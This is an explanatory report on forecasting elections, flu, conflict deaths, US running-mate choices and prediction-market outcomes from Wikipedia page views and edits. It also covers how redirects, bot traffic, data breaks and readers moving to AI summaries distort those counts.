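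Even the early advantage is hard to interpret, because a forecaster can improve the score by being vaguer. If a forecast is 4% and the outcome is 6%, the distance is 2 when the forecast's standard deviation is 1 point and 1 when it is 2 points. The October forecast had a very wide spread, and its average fell short of the peak.

The method's middle estimate of when flu would peak was within a week or two of the truth, but its forecasts gave little indication of how high the peak would be. Until close to the peak, the 90% range for its height was about 6 percentage points wide. That is wider than the 5.3-point gap between the lowest peak (2.4%) and the highest (7.7%) in the six seasons that McIver and Brownstein studied. The general view after the competition was that flu forecasts were still too uncertain to guide public health policy.

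Hickmann and colleagues never ran the method without Wikipedia data, so the data's contribution is unknown. It was probably modest, because the nowcast formula gives last week's flu level a weight of 0.955, which keeps the estimate close to that level when page views stay flat. Page views could give the spread model one extra week of information, which would be most useful when flu was rising fast.

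### Battle deaths and protests

In 2020 the Violence Early-Warning System, an academic forecasting project, ran a competition to forecast monthly changes in battle-related deaths in African countries. The political scientists Christian Oswald and Daniel Ohrenhofer entered a model that used Wikipedia data. They explain in The Loop's *Using Wikipedia for conflict forecasting* that they used views of a country's article as a proxy for international interest in the country, and the number of changes to the article as a proxy for controversy between political camps. They expected both to reflect tension before fighting escalated.

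The model already included the previous month's deaths, by far its most important input, so this was a fair test of whether Wikipedia data add to what a forecaster already knows. On months the model hadn't seen, country page views improved the forecasts and edits did not. Page views also did better than edits for films and shares. Many edits to an article such as "Mali" probably concern its geography, football or population figures rather than conflict.

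The researchers expected Wikipedia data to help predict sudden escalations, but the model followed long-term trends better than sharp changes. Readers abroad probably look up a country because fighting there is already in the news. Page views would then help distinguish countries with lasting conflicts from peaceful ones, but the previous month's death toll already does this fairly well.

The competition also required teams to submit their forecasts by September 30, 2020, before the months being predicted, and the organizers stored them for later scoring. The longest forecasts were for seven months ahead. Hardly any other studies of Wikipedia as a predictor have tested forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known.

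Oswald (2025), in *I still haven't found what I'm looking for*, has since widened the question to security-related incidents and several kinds of conflict deaths, using Google searches as well as Wikipedia. Oswald also argues that edits can signal protest, because articles related to human rights, elections or censorship attract more editing when a society argues about those subjects, and peaks in editing "coincide with, or precede," protests. A forecaster needs to know how often the peaks come first. A large protest prompts edits within hours, and a weekly or monthly total mixes those with any made earlier. Counting only the edits made before the first day of each protest, and checking how many peaks were followed by no protest, would show how well edits predict protests.

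### Old figures, missing figures

The studies differ most in what they compared Wikipedia with.

| Study | Outcome | Lead time | Forecast without Wikipedia | Gain from Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yasseri and Bright | Change in vote share, five countries | Up to a week | Previous result, news coverage, type of party | Error about a seventh smaller, on the data used for fitting |
| McIver and Brownstein | US flu | None (nowcast) | Google Flu Trends | Mean error of 0.27 points, not 0.42 |
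| Generous and colleagues | Seven diseases, nine countries | Up to 28 days | None | Not measured |
| Hickmann and colleagues | US flu, 2013–14 | Rest of the season | Average of past seasons | Not measured separately |
| The Loop | Battle deaths in Africa | Up to seven months | Past deaths and other data | Better with views, no better with edits |

Only the studies in the first and last rows tested whether page views improve on predictions from the last known value, and both report a gain. In the European elections, that value was five years old, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Wikipedia can add much less to flu forecasts, because last week's figure is already a good guide to this week's. By the same reasoning, Wikipedia should be most useful where the official figure is very old or doesn't exist.

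Generous and colleagues suggested building a model in a country with good disease records and using it in one without, by switching to the same articles in another language. To test this, they checked whether the articles whose page views tracked a disease in one country also did so in another. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score was 0.81 for flu in Japan and Thailand, 0.39 for dengue in Brazil and Thailand, and −0.20 for tuberculosis in China and Thailand.

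Countries without good health records tend to have few people online. Haiti and the areas with Ebola had severe epidemics but too few Wikipedia readers for page views to track them. In 2013, Iran had unreliable polls but many Persian Wikipedia readers, and page views did best there compared with polls.

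## Edits before announcements: what single cases show

Edits by insiders are too few to show up in studies of total edit counts, so the evidence for them comes from individual articles that someone edited oddly just before a piece of news. Most of the well-known cases involve American running mates. A presidential nominee picks a running mate from a short list and keeps the choice secret for a while before announcing it. Because the public looks the person up immediately after the announcement, campaign aides have a reason to tidy the article beforehand, and anyone watching the edit log can see their changes.

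### Palin and Biden, 2008

On Friday, August 29, 2008, the Republican nominee, John McCain, surprised most people by choosing Sarah Palin, the governor of Alaska, as his running mate. A user called YoungTrigg had begun overhauling Palin's biography at 2 a.m. on Thursday, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted by History News Network as *Don't Like Palin's Wikipedia Story?* The additions included a high school basketball nickname, "Sarah Barracuda", and early-morning moose hunts. Boing Boing (2008), quoting NPR, reported 30 mostly favorable changes by one user, who also played down a beauty pageant and an allegation that Palin had used her influence to get a former brother-in-law fired.

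Other editors objected to the edits and suspected that the campaign was involved (New Statesman, 2008), though the edits alone couldn't prove it. The political blogger cpd (2008) noticed that the article described Palin as the Republican vice-presidential candidate before the mass media had confirmed it.

Cyveillance, an internet-monitoring company in Virginia, had been watching the articles on likely running mates "on a lark". *Wikipedia Edits Forecast Vice Presidential Picks* (JimLane, 2008) summarizes the *Washington Post*'s report on what the company found. At about 5 p.m. on Thursday, Cyveillance's analysts noticed a spike in edits to Palin's article, some by users who were also editing McCain's. *Did someone forget to tell me about an Internet blackout?* (Sanchez, 2012) quotes the company's counts for Palin, Joe Biden and a runner-up in each party. The Democrat Barack Obama had chosen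 Biden a week earlier. The last column below compares the day before the announcement with the daily average over the previous five days.

| Person | Edits in previous five days | Edits on the day before | Day before ÷ earlier daily average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarah Palin (chosen) | 54 | 68 | 6.3 |
| Tim Pawlenty | 12 | 54 | 22.5 |
| Joe Biden (chosen) | 111 | 40 | 1.8 |
| Tim Kaine | 22 | 28 | 6.4 |

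In both cases, the right pick was the article with more edits, not the one with the bigger jump. Cyveillance's counts came out after the announcements, when it was easy to see which comparison worked.

Public information can explain Pawlenty's jump. The Minnesota governor abruptly canceled interviews on Thursday, which Linthicum (2008), in *McCain decides on his running mate*, took as a possible clue. Traders on the betting site InTrade also favored him, according to eWeek's *McCain VP*, so people had good reason to visit and update his article.

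In this contest, the edit count did better than the betting market, but Palin's article led Pawlenty's by only 14 edits. If YoungTrigg made all 30 changes on Thursday, Palin's article would have had only 38 edits without them, well behind Pawlenty's. Cyveillance found little overlap between the editors of Pawlenty's article and McCain's, which is stronger evidence than the edit count. But one reader who replied to JimLane's post wrote, "Now try using this to _predict_ something correctly," and others objected that people who follow politics closely would naturally edit both a nominee's article and a running mate's.

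The timing of the count also matters, because a count that runs slightly past the first news report measures the reaction to it. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that Palin's article received about 1,100 edits in the nine hours after the announcement. At that rate, matching Thursday's total took little more than half an hour.

### Trying it again

Micah Sifry of TechPresident revived the idea in August 2012, when Mitt Romney was choosing a Republican running mate. Franz, in *Is Wikipedia the key to unlocking Romney's VP nomination?*, followed Sifry's reasoning and named Paul Ryan, whom Romney chose on August 11. But Ryan's article had only 10 edits in the week or so that Franz counted, compared with nine for Marco Rubio and eight for Bobby Jindal. KERA News' *One Clue To Romney's Veep Pick* (2012) reported 11 edits each for Ryan and Rubio from August 2 to 6. A Daily Kos contributor applied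 the same theory and concluded that Romney might choose Rob Portman.

Portman looked like a good bet on August 7. When KERA first ran the NPR story, a single user had made 16 edits to Portman's article, and by the end of the day the article had 98. The story's author, Mark Memmott, wondered whether reports like his had prompted people to edit. By 7:45 the next morning, Chris Christie's article led with 40 edits, up from two the day before, followed by Ryan's with 39, up from nine.

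Meanwhile the comedian Stephen Colbert had urged viewers to edit their favorite contender's article, and Wikipedia's administrators restricted who could edit the leading contenders' pages, according to ABC News' *Colbert Causes Wikipedia to Lock Down Potential VP Pages* (2012). "The game is over," Sifry told Fox News. Nextgov's *The Wikipedia edit wars begin on Ryan's page* (2012) reported that Ryan's article had 10 edits on the day before his announcement, down from nearly 30 the day before that. Palin's article had been busiest on the day before hers. The restrictions may explain part of the drop, and because of them 2012 wasn't a fair test of the theory.

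The theory did better in 2016, when Hillary Clinton chose Tim Kaine as her running mate. In the weeks before her choice, Kaine's article had significantly more edits than any other contender's, according to *The Atlantic*, as described by The Intercept (2020). But betting markets had already made Kaine the clear favorite, at 52%, with Tom Vilsack next at 18% (Minott, 2016), so the editors may have been following the news. Keegan (2020) found that both editing and reading of articles related to Clinton and Donald Trump matched the campaign's major events.

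In June 2020 a Reddit user wrote a short program to count edits to the articles on possible Democratic running mates. Kamala Harris's article had the most, with 408 in three weeks, and Biden chose her that August. Fox News reported that her article had 500 revisions from May 9 to early July, mostly by one prolific editor, whom another editor accused of working through press releases from Harris's office. Even if that person had been working for Harris, the edits would have shown only that her side wanted the job, since Biden made the decision and his aides were the people who could leak it.

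Supporters of losing candidates also make flattering edits. Stanford University's *Inauthentic Editing* examined British Columbia's 2020 provincial election, when edits spiked on the articles about both rival party leaders. Partisans were making one leader look better and the other look worse, mostly from IP addresses or accounts that had never edited before. A burst of flattering edits from a new account, as in Palin's case, is therefore a weaker clue than it seems.

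There doesn't seem to be a well-known count like Sifry's or the Reddit user's for the choices of JD Vance and Tim Walz in 2024. The edit log covers both, so anyone could still make one.

### The Benoit edit, 2007

At 12:01 a.m. on June 25, 2007, someone without an account edited the article on the professional wrestler Chris Benoit to say he had missed a match because of personal reasons "stemming from the death of his wife Nancy". Police found the bodies of Benoit, his wife and their seven-year-old son at 2:30 that afternoon, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2007). Benoit had killed his wife and son and then himself.

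The Benoit edit looks more like inside knowledge than any of the 2008 edits. The New York Times pointed out that the IP address was in Stamford, Connecticut, home of World Wrestling Entertainment, Benoit's employer. Police had to consider whether the writer was a witness or had been involved.

The writer came forward that Friday on Wikinews, a news site connected to Wikipedia, posting from the same IP address. CBS News' *Web Post On Dead Wrestler Examined* quotes the writer calling the edit a "terrible coincidence" that began with rumors read online. The sheriff's report later identified the writer as a 19-year-old student at the University of Connecticut. Concussion Inc. had followed the case closely, and its *Benoit and Wikipedia (Yes, Again)* (2008) judged that the edit was almost surely a coincidence that grew out of fans' speculation, but still worth another look.

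The coincidence is less surprising because thousands of wrestling fans were guessing why Benoit had missed a big event. They already knew the reason was personal, and a death in the family is one of the first things people would guess. One fan typed that guess into Wikipedia. If Nancy Benoit had been alive on Monday, another editor would have deleted the sentence and no newspaper would have mentioned it.

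### Traders in prediction markets

Prediction markets now give people a direct reason to look for early clues. On Polymarket, one of the largest, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 4 cents means traders think the event has about a 4% chance. A trader who spotted an insider's edit before everyone else and bought at that price could get back 25 times the stake if the event happened.

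Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several suspicious trades, but none appears to document a trader who used Wikipedia views or edits.

Early on October 10, 2025, bets on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado surged hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bloomberg Government's *Unusual Polymarket Bets on Peace Prize Winner Spur Probe* (2025) reported that officials in Norway began looking for a leak. The five-member committee had reportedly made its decision the Monday before. Protos' *Polymarket traders accused of 'insider trading' Nobel Peace Prize* describes an account, "6741", opened just for this market. Its owner began buying more than ten hours before the announcement and spent $29,000 on Machado, but also $14,000 on Yulia Navalnaya, the widow of Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Someone who knew the winner would have had no reason to make the second bet,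 except perhaps as cover.

Other clues came from ordinary leaks. In December 2025, *Time*'s Person of the Year cover appeared in Polymarket's public chat room several hours early, according to Predictfolio's *What happened on Polymarket last week?* (2025). Traders also seem to have learned from an exposed web address that The Weeknd would finish ahead of Drake in Spotify's annual listening figures. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Traders Knew The Weeknd Was Going to Beat Drake* mentions an account that bought shares at 3.64 cents and made over $12,000, implying a stake of about $450.

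A prize is unlikely to leak through Wikipedia. A campaign wants its running mate's biography to read well on the day of the announcement, but the Nobel committee has no such interest in a laureate's biography. If all five members looked up Machado five times each, they would add 25 views, too few to distinguish from the normal variation in views of a well-known politician's page.

Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined every settled market on Polymarket, not only the famous cases of insider trading, and found that long shots in military markets won 52% of the time. Long shots should usually lose, so this is a strong sign that some traders had advance information, though it can't show who they were or how they got it. Nobody has done an equivalent study of Wikipedia edits.

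### How much one surge should change a forecast

Suppose a nominee has five equally likely candidates for running mate, and edits to a candidate's Wikipedia page surge before the announcement for 80% of those who are chosen and 30% of those who aren't. Over 100 such contests, 80 of the 100 people chosen would have a surge, as would 120 of the 400 people not chosen. Future running mates would account for 80 of the 200 surges, so one candidate's surge, taken alone, raises that candidate's chance from 20% to 40%, and the candidate will still probably not be chosen.

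A reporter who checks only the winner's article after each announcement will find a surge in 80 of 100 contests and may conclude that the method works 80% of the time, without reporting the 120 surges for losing candidates.

Checking all five articles gives a better forecast, because a surge is stronger evidence when the other candidates' articles don't have one. The chances below use the same invented rates and assume that one loser's surge doesn't make another's more likely.

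| Number of candidates with a surge | Chance for each of them |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 5 | 20% |

Only about 27% of contests would have exactly one surge. Real surges also tend to happen at the same time, as they did after the press coverage of August 2012, and a surge doesn't help a forecaster when everyone has one.

Press speculation causes another problem because it concentrates on the favorites. If the rates of 80% and 30% applied to a favorite with a 52% chance, like Kaine, a surge would raise that chance to 74%. But if press attention brings a surge to 80% of favorites whether or not they get the job, the chance stays at 52%.

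### What a proper test needs

A proper test would include every shortlisted person in every contest, with the lists drawn up before the announcements. The two main parties have had eight open contests for running mate since 2008, counting both in 2024. The researchers would also have to decide in advance whether to count edits or editors, whether to compare totals or jumps, how large a jump counts as a surge, and when to stop counting, which should be before the first news report that names the choice. They would need to settle these rules first because two reasonable rules gave opposite answers on the 2008 figures.

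With only eight contests and five candidates in each, random guessing would get one or two right on average, and the rule would need at least five to pass the usual 5% test. The researchers could add cabinet posts and Supreme Court nominations, where a small group also chooses in secret from a short list and has reason to care about the person's biography. They should also record the betting favorite when counting stops, because a rule that beats random guessing may still only be identifying the person everybody already expects.

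## How the counts can mislead, and how Wikipedia's traffic has changed

Forecasters who use Wikipedia data assume that when an article's view count rises, more people have become interested in its subject. But the count can also change because an editor renamed the article, a server failed to record its readers or a scraping program loaded it thousands of times. In the past few years, view counts have also fallen because people get the same facts from AI answers without opening Wikipedia.

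### Redirects and renamed pages

A redirect is a page with no text of its own that sends the reader to another page. Someone who opens "USA" on the English Wikipedia lands on the article "United States", but the view counts only toward "USA", according to Wikimedia's guide to its page-view tool. Hill and Shaw (2014) showed in *Consider the Redirect* that this matters for research, since 45% of the 9,729,989 article pages in their data were redirects.

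If a fifth of an article's readers always arrive through redirects, ignoring them does little harm, because a fitted formula adjusts for a constant share. A change of title does more harm, as with the films renamed before release. Suppose an editor renames an article that draws 6,000 views a week, and 2,000 of those views stay with the old title, now a redirect, while 4,000 move to the new one. A researcher who follows the old title sees readership drop by two-thirds, while one who follows the new title sees it rise from zero to 4,000. The weekly trading rule that Moat and colleagues tested would buy if it followed the old title and sell if it followed the new one.

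The page-view tool can add views of an article's redirects to its total. But redirects change over time, and Hill and Shaw warn that Wikimedia's published snapshots of them are incomplete, so reconstructing their full history requires reading every past version of every page. Redirects also distort comparisons between views and edits, since people hardly ever edit them. Hill wrote in the Community Data Science Collective's *New Paper* that redirects explain a big part of the surprisingly weak relation researchers had found between views and edits.

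### Missing data and the break in 2015

The film, stock index and flu studies used Wikipedia's old logs, which left out the mobile site and counted bots along with people. *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)* gives an official estimate that bots made about 15% of the recorded views. The share was probably higher for obscure articles, because crawlers visit every page at some minimum rate. At three crawls a day, an article gets 90 views a month even if nobody reads it. If people viewed the articles on two small films 10 and 100 times in a month, the logs would show 100 and 190 views, so a tenfold difference would look less than twofold.

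*Making our pageview data easily accessible* (Andreescu, 2015) announced the official interface for page-view data in December 2015. Its figures start in July 2015, include the mobile site and separate people from bots that identify themselves. Joining these figures to the old log creates false rises and falls. If 1,000 people a day read an article, 400 of them on the mobile site, the old log would have shown about 706 views, 600 from desktop readers and the rest from bots, while the new count shows 1,000. If only 50 of the 1,000 readers used the mobile site, with the same share of bots, the count would fall from 1,118 to 1,000.

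Nobody knows the size of the break precisely. *Wikipedia pageviews* estimates that the move to mobile explains between 10 and 40 percentage points of the long decline in English desktop views, and the treatment of bots between 5 and 20. The old and new series overlap for about a year, so a researcher could calculate a conversion factor for each article. But a factor measured in 2015 might be wrong for 2010, when fewer people read on their phones.

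Both series also have gaps. Besides the corrupt month in 2008, the Foundation has adjusted its totals for data lost between June 2021 and January 2022. In 2025 two servers stopped logging some requests, one of them from May 11 to July 23. Staff estimated on Wikimedia Phabricator, their public issue tracker, that about 2% of page views went missing. The longer failure affected a server covering northwestern Europe, so recorded readership there probably fell by more than 2%.

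The interface supplied no new figures for the English Wikipedia for about three days from April 17, 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator (2026). Staff later filled the gap, so a backtest run today would include data that a live forecaster didn't have at the time.

### Language editions instead of countries

Wikimedia keeps readers' locations for individual articles private, so the disease studies use language editions as proxies for countries. This works much better for some editions than others. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) cites estimates that 77% of German Wikipedia's traffic comes from Germany and 77% of French Wikipedia's from France, but only about 40% of English Wikipedia's from the United States.

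Page views of an English Wikipedia article are a weaker signal of American flu when Americans make up a small share of its readers. If Americans account for 40% of the views of "Influenza" and their views rise by half while everyone else's stay the same, the total rises by only 20%. A health scare in Britain or India that raises the total by 20% would have the same effect on a model that estimates American flu from that total.

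The share can also change. *Wikipedia pageviews* links a sharp fall in views in mid-2015 partly to China's block of Wikipedia. The block would have disrupted any model that used Chinese-language views to track disease in China, as Generous and colleagues had done for tuberculosis.

### Bots that pass for people

Until 2020 the Wikimedia Foundation counted every visitor as human unless it identified itself as a bot. Staff wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that identified bots made about 20% of requests and that bots' real share could be 5–8% higher. On May 1, 2020, they added a third label, "automated", for suspected bots that hide what they are, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update regular reporting to reflect break-out of "automated" traffic*. By 2025 bots accounted for 35% of page views and 65% of the traffic that costs most to serve, according to the Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*.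 Bots cost more because they request pages that hardly anyone reads, which the Foundation's servers don't keep ready in fast memory.

In May 2025 many bots got past the filter. Views labeled as human were 9% higher than a year earlier, and those from Brazil were up 440%, from 275 million to 1.5 billion, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *NEW BUG REPORT* (2025). The filter accepted any visitor with fewer than 10 page views before running its other checks, one of which flags visitors who load pages at a rate of more than 30 a minute. A bot that loaded five pages in five seconds, a rate of 60 a minute, and then stopped never reached that check. The bots made short bursts like this from many addresses.

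The engineers noticed that the bots followed every link on a page, including links to "diffs", which are comparisons of two versions of an article that few readers open. They wrote a rule to detect groups of addresses that request diffs in suspicious patterns, such as several addresses in one country requesting diffs of the same article within an hour. In an early test, the rule removed 3–4% of apparently human traffic on an ordinary day in April and about 85% on the worst day in May. The 85% presumably refers to the worst-affected traffic, such as Brazil's, since the worldwide total had risen by only 9%. The 3–4% could be real readers wrongly flagged as bots, or bots that had been there all along.

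The Foundation then recalculated its figures from March 21 to August 31, 2025, according to *Backfill datasets affected by automated traffic detection issues* on Wikimedia Phabricator. Forecasts made from page views in June 2025 therefore used inflated numbers that researchers can no longer download. The Foundation normally keeps detailed request logs for only 90 days and had to extend that limit to make the correction, so it can't correct earlier years in the same way.

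Another wave began that autumn. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Inflated user traffic since November 2025* (2025) reports that between October and November 2025, apparently human views rose by about 260% in Vietnam and more than doubled in Hong Kong and the Philippines. Many of the Vietnamese requests came through an internet provider whose home connections scrapers use to look like ordinary readers. Small language editions were affected most, and articles on places took over their lists of most-read pages. Volunteers, including one from the Afrikaans edition, complained in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025* that they had no reliable statistics left.

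The extra traffic was still there in January 2026. On April 7 engineers added a list of technical fingerprints, which are details a program reveals when it connects, and planned to correct the figures back to November, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. They decided to review the list periodically instead of letting entries expire, because the old bots could return unnoticed if an entry expired.

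### Counts that someone raises on purpose

The most-viewed article on the English Wikipedia in April 2026 was "Nahui Ollin", about an Aztec concept. A staff member concluded in Wikimedia Phabricator's *"Nahui Ollin" is enwiki's top-viewed article in April 2026* (2026) that someone was running a campaign to raise that page's count, mostly through home internet connections, and that the filter had missed it. The requests took almost no resources to serve, so the campaign didn't set off the alarms that protect the Foundation's servers.

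Anyone who can push an unknown article to the top of the list could easily double the readership of an ordinary one, such as the little-read company articles in Wei and Wang's study. Nobody is known to have inflated views to mislead a forecast, probably because little money has depended on such forecasts. If traders began to use a published rule, others would have a reason to try. Edits are easier to inflate than views but harder to hide, as the rush to edit the articles on possible running mates showed in 2012.

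Page views can mislead even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. The Pew Research Center (2026) left "Cleopatra" out of its ranking because Google's voice assistant had offered it as an example query, which sent people with no particular interest in her to the article. Pew also dropped any page with a mobile share of views below 5% or above 95%, since such extremes suggest bots. That test is quick and catches crude campaigns, but a page with 1,000 normal readers and 1,000 desktop bots would pass it.

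### How many readers has Wikipedia lost?

The Foundation's Movement Insights team publishes average monthly page views for all its projects, for years ending in June.

| Year ending in June | Average monthly views (billions) |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 16.9 |
| 2021 | 17.4 |
| 2022 | 16.8 |
| 2023 | 18.1 |
| 2024 | 19.4 |
| 2025 | 18.0 |

The total fell by 7% in the last year, but it is a poor guide to human readership because the table still counts bots that don't identify themselves. Marshall Miller of the Foundation gave a better figure in *New user trends on Wikipedia* in October 2025. After the new bot rules were applied, human page views over the previous few months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The bots that arrived in November make it hard to give a comparable figure for 2026.

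Independent data suggest a longer decline. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, cites estimates from the web-analytics firm Similarweb that monthly visits to Wikipedia fell by over 1.1 billion, or 23%, between 2022 and 2025. The Foundation's table, which counts page views, shows a 7% rise from the year ending in June 2022 to the year ending in June 2025. One visit can include several page views, so the two measures can differ, but undetected bots are a likely reason for much of the gap.

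In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation calls the decline a structural shift and links it to people getting Wikipedia's content through AI summaries, chatbots and other sites. Nearly 90% of its visitors have historically arrived through Google. The Signpost article presents a generational change as a more likely main cause than AI summaries.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured part of the effect of AI search summaries on Wikipedia's traffic. Google began showing AI Overviews, written summaries above the search results, to everyone in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until early 2025. The researchers compared 499,927 English articles with their German versions. After the change, average monthly visits from search engines fell 15.7% per English article, from 4,222 to 3,559, and 10.8% per German article, from 624 to 557. Search traffic to the English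 articles therefore fell about 5.5% relative to the German ones (0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945). The same comparison with French versions gave a relative fall of 4.8%.

About two-thirds of the drop in English traffic also appeared in German, where Google's AI Overviews can't have been the main cause. Some of the drop may be seasonal, because the earlier months ran from December to April and the later ones from May to December. A comparison with Japanese articles up to July 2024 gave a much larger effect, 16.5%, so the estimate depends heavily on the comparison used. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google also disputes the measure of search visits. The data end in December 2024, so the estimate doesn't cover the later spread of Overviews.

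Chatbots are harder to assess because people use them without going through a search engine. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), which covers 25 years of editing on the English Wikipedia, concludes from earlier research that views "loosely" appear to have decreased after the release of ChatGPT. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study by Lyu and colleagues of recently created, popular articles. Those most similar to what ChatGPT would write lost more readers than the others, but the evidence that editing fell was weaker.

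The loss also varies widely by subject. Loess (2026) found in *Wikipedia pageviews in R* that articles on statistics had lost more than half their readers in four years. If many of those readers were students who now ask a chatbot, articles on economics may have lost a similar share.

A burst of edits is also weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it used to be, because someone who uses a chatbot can save far more edits in an evening. *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away* (Bri, Soni and HaeB, 2025) reported a rise in blocks of editors over text written by language models. Editor counts from before and after November 2025 aren't directly comparable, because the English Wikipedia replaced logged-out editors' IP addresses with temporary names that month. A person whose connection changed address twice used to count as three editors and now usually counts as one, because the name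 stays with the browser.

### What this does to a formula fitted in 2010

Mestyán and colleagues' film formula counted each recorded page view as a fixed number of dollars. They estimated that number from logs that included bots and left out mobile readers. The counts now include mobile readers and exclude most bots, and some filmgoers have stopped using Wikipedia. The first change would raise the old formula's forecasts and the other two would lower them, so only testing would show whether it would now forecast too much or too little.

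The four invented films show how a decline in views affects forecasts even if the counting method stays the same. The formula for the day before release was $299 per view minus $14.8 million. The table gives its forecasts, in millions of dollars, for the original views, an even decline and an uneven decline. Both declines cut the four films' total views by 10%, but in the uneven one film C loses 40% of its views and the others lose none.

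| Film | Actual revenue | Original forecast | Every film loses 10% | Only C loses views | Only C, views scaled up | Only C, formula refitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 26 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| D | 75 | 75 | 66 | 75 | 85 | 76 |

A uniform 10% fall in views lowers the forecast by 12% for film D and 26% for film A, because the $14.8 million that the formula subtracts doesn't shrink with the views. The films keep their order and the correlation with revenue doesn't change, so raising the formula's revenue per view from $299 to $332 restores every forecast.

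When only film C loses views, scaling all the counts up by the overall 10% makes the forecast for D $10 million too high and still leaves the forecast for C at half its actual revenue. Refitting the formula to the new counts gives a better forecast for D but a worse one for A. The typical error is nearly three times what it was before the decline, because C now has the view count of a small film and the counts no longer distinguish it from one.

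Other methods are less affected by gradual changes in traffic. The weekly trading rule compares an article only with its own previous three weeks, so a steady decline of 10% a year shifts the comparison by about 0.4%. But a sudden change in the bot filter would move hundreds of articles in the same direction at once, and the rule would give trading signals that had nothing to do with the economy.

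### Repairs and their limits

Researchers can divide an article's views by Wikipedia's total, as Osborne and colleagues and Hickmann and colleagues did. This corrects for a uniform decline, but only if the total excludes bots. In May 2025 the uncorrected total was 9% above the previous year's, while human readership was probably about 8% below it, so hidden bots were adding about 18% to human views. If the bots ignored an article, dividing its views by that total would have made its share about 16% too low. Dividing by the views of similar articles, such as all new films, is better because it also corrects for a decline that affects the whole subject, but it still can't correct the count for film C.

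Refitting works best where official figures arrive often. A flu model can be refitted every week, and Priedhorsky and colleagues found in 2017, before most of these changes, that old training data did little harm. A film model has only a few hundred new cases a year, and its weights are out of date by the time those cases have accumulated. For elections to the European Parliament, the last result is up to five years old, and what the count measures has changed several times since. Any model also has to be fitted without mixing corrected and uncorrected months.

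Comparing Wikipedia's counts with Google searches or news coverage helps to expose faults. If an article's views triple while searches and news stay flat, the most likely cause is a bot or a new link to the article. However, the sources share some weaknesses. Most Wikipedia readers have come through Google, so someone who asks a chatbot instead can disappear from both counts. Forecasters should also save each day's figures as they come out, because the Foundation may later correct them, and testing on the corrected figures would make the forecasts look better than they could have been at the time.
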